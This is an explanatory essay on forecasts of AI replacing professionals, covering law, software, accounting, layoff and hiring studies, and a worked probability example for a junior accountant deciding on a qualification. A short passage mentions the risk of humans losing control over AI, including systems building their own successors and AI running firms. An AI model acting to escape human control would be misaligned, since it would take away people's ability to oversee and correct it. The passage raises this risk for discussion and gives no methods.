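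Curl and colleagues also argue that clients in a lawsuit want to win, which depends on being better than the other side. If AI lets both sides write ten times as many motions, neither is closer to winning, and both may still need as many lawyers as before. The move to digital documents may have had a similar effect. Documents became far easier to search, but there were far more of them, and lawyers could overwhelm their opponents with them. Large American companies' average litigation costs in big cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, though Curl and colleagues admit that the evidence on the cause is weak. The argument doesn't apply to work such as drafting a will, where there is no opposing side.

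Finally, people limit how fast the work can go. A judge has to read what the lawyers file, and a client has to understand the contract before signing it. Drafting these documents faster does not shorten the time either of them needs.

Accountability rules give lawyers only limited protection. Requiring a licensed lawyer to take responsibility for every opinion keeps at least one lawyer in the process, but it doesn't limit how many opinions one lawyer can sign. If AI drafts well enough for one lawyer to take responsibility for the work of five, the profession could lose four-fifths of its jobs with the rule still in place, unless demand grows. Legislators can also change the rule. Curl and colleagues themselves want reforms that would make AI legal help easier to offer.

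#### Software

Programmers have few such rules to protect them, and they use AI more than almost anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, therefore treat software as the test case. They divide the work into three parts: deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering something the team can answer for. AI has reduced the work of execution but has hardly reduced the other two parts, which depend on understanding the customer, the business and the existing code.

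A study they cite followed 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. AI agents increased the number of lines of code they wrote eightfold, but they released only 30% more software. That is about what one would expect if writing code was never most of the job. Narayanan guesses that execution was a third of the work. If AI reduced that third to nothing, the same team could complete

1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5

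times as much, and no further improvement in coding would add anything. In another dataset, of open-source developers who had agreed to be logged, only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the developers' finished changes.

A team that gets 1.5 times as much done could be a third smaller if nobody wanted more software. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to want much more, as they have whenever programming became easier. The US had almost no programmers in 1950 and has millions now. But their evidence also gives reason for caution. For over twenty years, the US government has counted "programmers", who mainly carry out the work, separately from "software engineers", who also decide what to do and deliver the result. The number of programmers has been shrinking, and they are paid less than software engineers. A profession can thrive while people who mostly carry out the work lose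 their jobs.

### If AI could do the rest as well

All of these obstacles depend on AI having limits. A sufficiently capable AI might do the remaining tasks, manage its own adoption and run firms that compete with existing ones.

*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan imagined chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI. The post argues that an AI able to do that thinks about as generally as a human being, which makes "normal" an odd word for it. It is also hard to see which decisions in a law firm such an AI couldn't make. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that once AI can make a decision, every competitor can use it to do so, and the advantage moves to harder decisions that people still make. But this assumes that there is always a harder decision at which people add something. In chess there isn't,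 and they agree that a player with a chess program can hardly do better than follow it. They expect few real tasks to be like chess, but that is a forecast about capability, so it can't also be a reason why capability doesn't matter.

Firms might adopt AI faster than they adopted electricity. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory floor, retrain the workers or write down what the foreman knew, but an AI that could read a firm's files, sit in on its meetings and rebuild its software might do much of the equivalent work. Adoption could then take years rather than decades. The AI would still need permission to see the files, and people would still have to trust the result.

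Competition from new firms may be the hardest objection to answer. Suppose an accounting firm with 1,000 staff needs 15 years to reorganise around AI, while a new firm with 20 accountants is built around it from the start. If the new firm charges half as much, clients will leave the old one, and its slow reorganisation won't protect its staff. Investors have already begun buying ordinary businesses such as accounting firms and dental practices to rebuild them around AI, though Narayanan and Kapoor think this may turn out to be hype. Law is better protected than software, where newcomers face almost no barriers, because most US states restrict who may share in legal fees.

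Narayanan argues that a world in which AI owns firms and hires and fires people would already be a catastrophe for democracy and human dignity, so voters and governments should prevent it. But a forecast has to predict whether they will. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes a more basic assumption, that people can keep AI under control without technical breakthroughs. If they can't, accountability offers little protection. Anthropic also says in *When AI builds itself* that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of losing control.

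The reply is a good argument against treating "diffusion takes decades" as a law of nature. But it describes an AI that doesn't exist yet, so it doesn't show that the professions are about to disappear. The systems of late 2026 still fail to meet an employer's standard on most complete pieces of work. If that changes, the history of electricity's adoption will be a much poorer guide than it is today.

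### What has happened to jobs

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, gives the best-known estimate of automation's effect on jobs: 47% of US employment was at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne asked machine learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model to extend those labels to 702 occupations using descriptions of the work. The model gave accountants a 94% probability of automation and lawyers 3.5%.

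Ten years later, the US had more people in work and more accountants. That doesn't strictly refute the estimate, which covered what machines could do and left out prices, laws and new jobs. But many newspapers presented it as a forecast of job losses, and it was a poor forecast. The ranking has also held up poorly, since drafting contracts was one of the tasks AI learned early.

Michael Handel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics checked more directly, by collecting employment figures from 1999 to just before the pandemic for jobs that people often cite as at risk (*Technology and Job Categories in Decline*, 2022). According to *AI Hasn’t Been So Bad for Jobs*, he picked 11 such occupations, and employment rose in many of them between 2008 and 2018. His data stop before ChatGPT, so they are evidence about how past warnings fared, but not about the effects of language models.

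#### Layoffs since 2022

In 2026 several companies blamed AI for large layoffs, or let others do so. Narayanan and Kapoor examined the software cases they could find and concluded that each had an explanation other than AI. Block cut 4,000 jobs and credited AI, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap cut about 1,000 jobs after an activist investor demanded savings. Intuit cut 3,000, and its chief executive denied that the cuts had anything to do with AI.

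Surveys suggest that this is common. In one, 59% of US hiring managers said they emphasized AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than a shortage of money. In another, of over 1,000 executives, 21% had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% had made them because of AI already in use. Executives who believe a forecast can therefore eliminate jobs before the technology replaces the workers.

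Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies to tick a box on their layoff notices if automation is a reason. By late May 2026, one company had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers, or 0.2%. The true share is probably higher, because companies have little to gain from ticking the box.

#### Hiring

Layoffs are a poor measure of AI's effect on employment, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Firing people is expensive, and a firm that wants fewer staff can replace fewer of those who leave. They cite a study by Federal Reserve economists, who found that employment of US coders, broadly defined, kept growing after ChatGPT's release, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. The study doesn't count people who became self-employed, so the real slowdown may be smaller.

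Narayanan and Kapoor read this as reassuring, and for now it is, but losing three percentage points of growth a year adds up. If an occupation would have grown by 5% a year and grows by 2% instead, after ten years it has 22% more jobs than at the start but 25% fewer than it would have had, even if nobody was fired.

Job losses from AI would affect young workers first. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford examined the records of a large US payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. This is the best evidence for Dario Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level jobs, though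 the decline is much smaller than the one he warned of.

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations in Denmark and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had changed neither by more than about 1%, and users saved about 3% of their working time on average.

The two results can both be right. The Danish study covers workers of all ages who already had jobs, while the American one finds its effect among people trying to get their first job. The studies also cover different countries and years. The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before coding agents were very useful. The American figure may also partly reflect something other than AI, such as technology companies hiring too many people during the pandemic and then stopping. Brynjolfsson and colleagues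 adjusted for shocks that hit a whole firm, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

How many translators have lost jobs depends on how one counts. In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses. In July 2026 Narayanan said that their employment had stayed more or less stable, although AI had nearly matched human translators almost a decade earlier. Both statements may be true, since many translators are freelancers, and a freelancer who loses clients isn't counted as a lost job.

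#### Adoption and productivity

Generative AI gained users faster than the personal computer did, but it may have spread more slowly when measured by hours of use. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while PCs took three years to reach 20%. But somebody who asks a chatbot one question a month counts as a user, and a chatbot is free to try, whereas a PC cost thousands of dollars.

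The productivity figures disagree for a similar reason. They are eight times as much code, 30% more releases and 3% of working time saved, and each measures something further from the AI's own output than the one before. In the GitHub study, the mobile apps that developers released gained no users overall, because people have limited time for apps. Companies' internal software has more room to grow, since it can take over work that staff now do by hand.

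If AI affects professions through hiring, the effects will differ between them. Hospitals plan radiology training posts years ahead, and they kept adding them after Hinton told them to stop. A software company or an accounting firm can just advertise fewer junior jobs. That leads to a shortage later, when the firm needs experienced people and too few have had the chance to learn.

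## How a professional can weigh a forecast

A junior accountant who has to decide this winter whether to start a three-year qualification can't wait for economists to agree about AI and hiring. She can still get a usable answer out of a forecast, in seven steps:

1. Restate the forecast with a threshold and a date.
2. Separate what AI will be able to do from what employers will do about it.
3. Compare the forecast with two or three classes of similar ones.
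4. Look up how the forecaster, or similar forecasters, have scored.
5. Ask what the forecaster gains or loses by the claim.
6. Average independent forecasts of the same event.
7. Write down what would change her mind.

Mustafa Suleyman's February 2026 prediction is a good one for an accountant to practise on, because he named her profession and the final deadline is only eight months away.

### From a headline to a number

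A professional should start from the original wording, because news reports sometimes overstate forecasts and sometimes understate them. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, wrote that Dario Amodei predicted AI could wipe out all white-collar jobs, but his warning in Axios concerned half of the entry-level ones. Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, reduced the warning to "some" entry-level jobs, a claim that even a few layoffs would fulfil. Neowin's *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers* presented Suleyman's clarification in June as a change of belief. But in the interview, transcribed in *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, he said that AI would go on to automate jobs and roles as well as tasks, and that people could quibble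 over whether this takes a few years, a decade or 20 years.

The threshold for success can matter more than the choice of forecaster. Much of what Suleyman predicted was true when he said it if the standard is OpenAI's GDPval test, where the best AI already matched or beat professionals on 74% of tasks in February 2026. But the accountant wants to know about work she could send to a client. She can judge Suleyman by the strict version of his claim, which is that by 12 August 2027 AI will do more than half of a published list of accountants' computer tasks well enough that practising accountants accept the work without correction. She should also require the AI to start from real client files.

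Even the strict version covers only what AI can do. Her pay also depends on whether firms respond by needing far fewer qualified accountants. The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) argues that people who predict the end of office work underrate what other people's jobs involve, and that more output from AI could create more coordination and decision-making work. Accountability rules may also slow firms down. Suppose she gives a 50% chance that firms would cut jobs or pay within about three years if the strict version came true. That number is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it.

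Three comparisons help with the probability of the claim itself, and they disagree. Of five prominent AI predictions that had come due by September 2026, only one came true, which suggests about 20%. Forecasts of test scores have mostly been too slow since 2022, which suggests more. If AI's odds of success on whole freelance projects kept growing as fast as they did between October 2025 and mid-2026, AI would complete half of the projects by around January 2027. (Better software around the models helped, so the trend may not last.)

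Suleyman has no published list of scored forecasts, so a reader has to rely on the record of company leaders as a group. Todd's rule of thumb for those leaders, extended to an 18-month forecast, gives a date between August 2027 and August 2030. Suleyman's deadline is at the very start of that range. In November, no model met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any of its tasks. Given this evidence, 20% is a reasonable starting probability for the strict version of the forecast, though someone who trusts the freelance trend could defend 40%.

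### What forecasters gain or lose

Suleyman runs a division that sells Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Neowin reports that his February comments also covered a $140 billion infrastructure budget for training Microsoft's own models, and such spending is easier to defend if offices will soon rely on AI. By June he also faced some pressure to soften his claims. His interviewer suggested that AI leaders had done so after a political backlash. Suleyman replied that his views hadn't changed in six months, and pointed to a book he had written three years earlier about AI's risks. Founders who need investors have a similar reason to promise fast progress, as do charities that raise money by warning about it.

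People who play AI down have motives too. A professional body represents members whose fees depend on the belief that the work needs a qualified person. Someone who spent years qualifying won't enjoy concluding that software can do the job. Critics of AI build an audience by challenging big claims, and Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding *AI as Normal Technology* into a book. These motives don't imply dishonesty, since people can sincerely hold beliefs they have a stake in. The accountant has a stake as well. If she dreads three years of evening study, a forecast that the qualification will become pointless may seem more convincing than it should.

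A forecaster with a motive to make a claim might make it whether or not it was true, so the claim alone tells a professional little. But a motive doesn't refute evidence. If a seller publishes a test that outsiders can repeat, the result depends on how the AI performed rather than on the seller's motive, although the seller can still choose which tests to publish.

### Averaging forecasts

Averaging forecasts makes sense only if they predict the same event. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the Nobel laureate economist Daron Acemoglu expects firms to automate only about 5% of tasks profitably in the near term. He and Suleyman, who said "most", could both be right, because Acemoglu is counting tasks that are worth automating and Suleyman is counting tasks that AI can do. An average of their figures would therefore be meaningless.

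So the accountant should ask people directly about her strict version. If a developer of audit software says 35%, a sceptical economist says 5%, and her own estimate is 20%, the average is 20%.

Averaging works because different people's mistakes partly cancel out, which they can't do if everybody makes the same mistake. If r is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, n forecasters are worth as much as

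n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.5, ten forecasters are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, and even a thousand would be worth slightly less than two. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI companies and the people who forecast AI share social networks and incentives, so their errors probably do go together. Three people from different fields may therefore be more useful to her than ten speakers from one AI conference.

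### What should change her mind, and by how much

Bayes' rule gives the size of an update. Let p be the probability she starts with, a the chance of seeing a piece of evidence if the claim is true, and b the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Her new probability is

ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

Suppose that next spring an AI company announces a model that "works like a professional accountant". Companies like to announce such things, so she puts the chance at 90% if the claim is true and 80% if it is false. Starting from 20%, she gets

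(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18/0.82 ≈ 22%

Now suppose that her own firm runs a blind trial. AI and several accountants work from the same old client files, and partners mark the results without knowing whose they are. She thinks AI would match the accountants with a chance of 60% if the claim is true and 15% if it is false. If it does match them, her probability becomes

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8) = 0.12/0.24 = 50%

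| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company announces success | 90% | 80% | 22% |
| No announcement | 10% | 20% | 11% |
| AI succeeds in a blind trial | 60% | 15% | 50% |
| AI fails in a blind trial | 40% | 85% | 11% |
| A seller runs ten such trials and publishes only the best | Nearly 100% | 80% | 24% |

The trial is stronger evidence because its result would probably be different if the claim were false, while the company would probably make its announcement anyway. A forecaster's motive matters for the same reason, since the more a company gains from announcing success, the more likely it is to do so without having achieved it. If a company that usually publicizes its successes said nothing, that would lower her estimate about as much as a failed trial.

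The last row shows how selective reporting weakens good evidence. If AI has a 15% chance of passing one blind trial when the claim is false, its chance of passing at least one of ten independent trials is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. If a seller runs ten trials and reports only one that AI passed, that result is almost as uninformative as a press release.

She should write these numbers down before the results come in, because afterwards she may be tempted to decide that the trial was unfair or that she had expected the result all along. Sarma and colleagues recommend similar triggers for governments. For example, they say that if an AI completes software projects of several weeks without help, planners should revise any assumption that progress will be slow. But they point out that AI has passed professional examinations without any dramatic change in policy, and they advise against automatic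 responses because it is hard to know in advance what a milestone will mean. If the trial succeeds, the accountant should reconsider her decision, but she should not abandon her studies immediately.

### Whether to start a three-year qualification

In the slow scenario, accountants are still checking AI's work in the mid-2030s, much as they do now. In the fast one, AI does most routine work by about 2031, but clients still pay well for advice and a signature. In the very fast one, Suleyman's claim comes true in its strict form, and firms cut jobs or pay before she has been qualified for long.

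The table gives invented payoffs in thousands of dollars over ten years, compared with staying in her present job. The last three columns show average payoffs, weighted by the probability of each scenario. The slow and fast scenarios have probabilities of 50% and 40% in the 10% column, 20% and 30% in the 50% column, and 10% and 20% in the 70% column.

| Choice | Slow | Fast | Very fast | Average if very fast is 10% likely | If 50% | If 70% |
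|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start and finish whatever happens | 90 | 30 | −60 | 51 | −3 | −27 |
| Start, but stop after a year if things move very fast | 90 | 30 | −20 | 55 | 17 | 1 |
| Wait a year, then start unless things move very fast | 75 | 15 | 0 | 43.5 | 19.5 | 10.5 |
| Take a short course in checking AI's work | 20 | 25 | 10 | 21 | 16.5 | 14 |

The 10% comes from multiplying her earlier estimates of a 20% chance that the claim is true and a 50% chance that firms then react quickly. It leaves out the chance that AI reaches the same level a few months late. On these numbers, she should start now and be ready to stop. Waiting would cost her $11,500 on average, because in most cases her higher pay would start a year later.

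The short course is the only choice that gains money in all three scenarios, though it never gains much. Waiting never loses money. Starting with the option to stop does well in the slow and fast scenarios and loses a tolerable amount in the very fast one. Committing to all three years is never better than starting with that option. The option to stop is worth $4,000 on average if the very fast scenario has a 10% chance, and $20,000 if it has a 50% chance.

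Compared with starting now, waiting saves $20,000 in the very fast scenario and costs $15,000 in the other two. If p is the chance of the very fast scenario, the two choices are equal when

20p = 15(1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 43%. So she doesn't need to settle whether Suleyman's claim deserves 20% or 40%, since with a 50% chance that firms react quickly, the very fast scenario gets only 10% or 20%. Even a successful blind trial would raise it only to 25%. To prefer waiting, she would also have to change her mind about employers. If the claim had a 50% chance and she were 90% sure that firms would react quickly, the very fast scenario would reach 45%. After a certain point, then, talking to partners at accounting firms would teach her more than reading about the next model.

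Besides the payoffs, the answer depends on whether a year is long enough to reveal which scenario she is in and whether she can bear the loss. If a year is too short, she can't know when to stop, and waiting only postpones the same gamble. A person with debts and two children might reasonably choose the short course, even though its average payoff is lower.

### Whether such probabilities can guide action

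All of this relies on rough probabilities, which some critics think can do more harm than good. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make that case about estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases or a reliable theory. Insurers have records of car accidents, and astronomers can work out the danger from asteroids with physics and counts of small impacts. Neither exists for extinction by AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor call the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the higher estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times the lower ones from superforecasters.

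When forecasters disagree, a good record on ordinary questions can't settle who is right. If one forecaster knew the true probability of every event, and another knew it too but never gave a probability below 1%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get the better Brier score, a measure of accuracy. Averaging forecasts doesn't help either if most forecasters share the same bias. A government that restricts people's freedom also owes them a reason they could accept, and a guess can't provide one.

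Narayanan and Kapoor limit this argument to public policy. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful if the milestones are well defined, but often they aren't. For example, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the figure, but only because the question defines parity by graduate examinations in mathematics, physics and computer science, and results on those exams are weak evidence of whether AI will replace workers.

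The accountant is in a better position than a government because she doesn't have to justify her numbers to anybody else, the event isn't extremely rare, and she can compare her forecast with similar ones. But the criticism applies to her 50% for how employers will react, which has no theory behind it and few precedents.

Defenders of probabilities reply that people who refuse to name a number still act on one. Suppose the accountant says that nobody can know how fast AI will move, and therefore waits a year. If she cares about her average payoff, waiting makes sense only if the very fast scenario has more than a 43% chance, an estimate she might well reject if she considered it. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly argued that if the risk is too uncertain to justify restricting AI, it is also too uncertain to support a confident claim that restrictions are unnecessary.

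A professional can also choose without using probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that help across a range of risk estimates. An accountant could do something similar by comparing each choice with the best one in each scenario and picking the choice whose largest shortfall is smallest. She would then wait, because waiting is never more than $15,000 worse than the best choice, while starting with the option to stop could be $30,000 worse. But this rule gives the same answer whether the very fast scenario has a 1% or a 50% chance. If the chance is about 10%, following the rule costs her $11,500 on average.

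The hidden-number reply is right that she can't avoid betting on the future, but that doesn't make her 10% estimate reliable. She can still rely on her choice because every figure from zero to 43% leads to it. If her payoffs had put the dividing line at 12%, the calculation would have been nearly useless, and she would have done better to look for an option she could easily reverse.

### Advice to professionals

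Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes an AI writing assistant, published *Something big is happening in AI* in February 2026. The essay had 65 million views within days, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*. Shumer (2026) compares the moment to February 2020, just before the Covid shutdowns. He describes telling an AI what software he wants, leaving for four hours, and coming back to a finished product. He thinks lawyers, doctors and accountants are next.

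His forecasts do badly on the first step of the procedure. He wrote that "the capability for massive disruption could be here by the end of this year", but gave no threshold, so we won't be able to tell at the end of December 2026 whether he was right. He also wrote that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, it is almost certain to do it near perfectly in six months. This claim is easier to check because the six months ended in August, and Epoch AI's results from the autumn count against it. His main evidence also comes from software, where running a program can show whether it works.

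In *Something big is happening in AI*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agree with Matt Shumer's essay that AI now completes complex tasks at record speed, but call its tone and other conclusions irresponsible. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objects that the essay's evidence is almost entirely personal. He adds that its comparison with Covid fails because AI, unlike a virus, has to get through procurement, regulation and liability rules.

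These are good objections to Shumer's dates, but much of his practical advice doesn't depend on the dates. His advice to build up savings and be careful with new debt is sensible in all three of the accountant's scenarios. He also recommends experimenting with AI for an hour a day for six months, or roughly 180 hours. Even in the slow scenario, this would make her better at using software that her firm will probably buy. Narayanan, who expects much slower change, also thinks that jobs will become radically different and that people will have to adapt. Shumer's case is weaker when he warns that the usual path to a stable professional job leads to the most exposed roles. If the accountant dropped her qualification for that reason and the slow scenario came true, she would lose $90,000.

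His best suggestion is to try AI on real work, because readers then don't have to rely on the word of someone who sells it. But he also tells them to rephrase and try again when the first attempt disappoints. Retrying helps people learn a tool, but anyone testing how well it works should count every attempt, just as a seller shouldn't publish only the best of ten trials.

Professional bodies mostly advise their members on how to use AI properly today, not on how to weigh forecasts. In its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, the American Bar Association told lawyers to understand what their AI tools can and can't do, to check the output as carefully as the task requires, and to get a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from it. It also called it conceivable that lawyers will eventually have to use such tools to do some work competently, which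 is the closest the opinion comes to a forecast. Under the international ethics code for accountants, revised in 2023, accountants should judge whether a technology's output suits its purpose before relying on it. Neither document gives a date or a probability for AI replacing anyone, so neither would help much with a decision about the next three years. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which stresses that AI assists doctors. This is a prediction of sorts and may prove correct, but it comes from an organisation whose members would lose if it were wrong.

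Confidentiality rules affect how a professional should test AI. Shumer suggests that accountants give it a client's full tax return and see what it finds. US law limits what tax preparers may disclose without the client's consent, so an accountant should get that consent first or use invented returns with the kinds of mistakes found in real ones.
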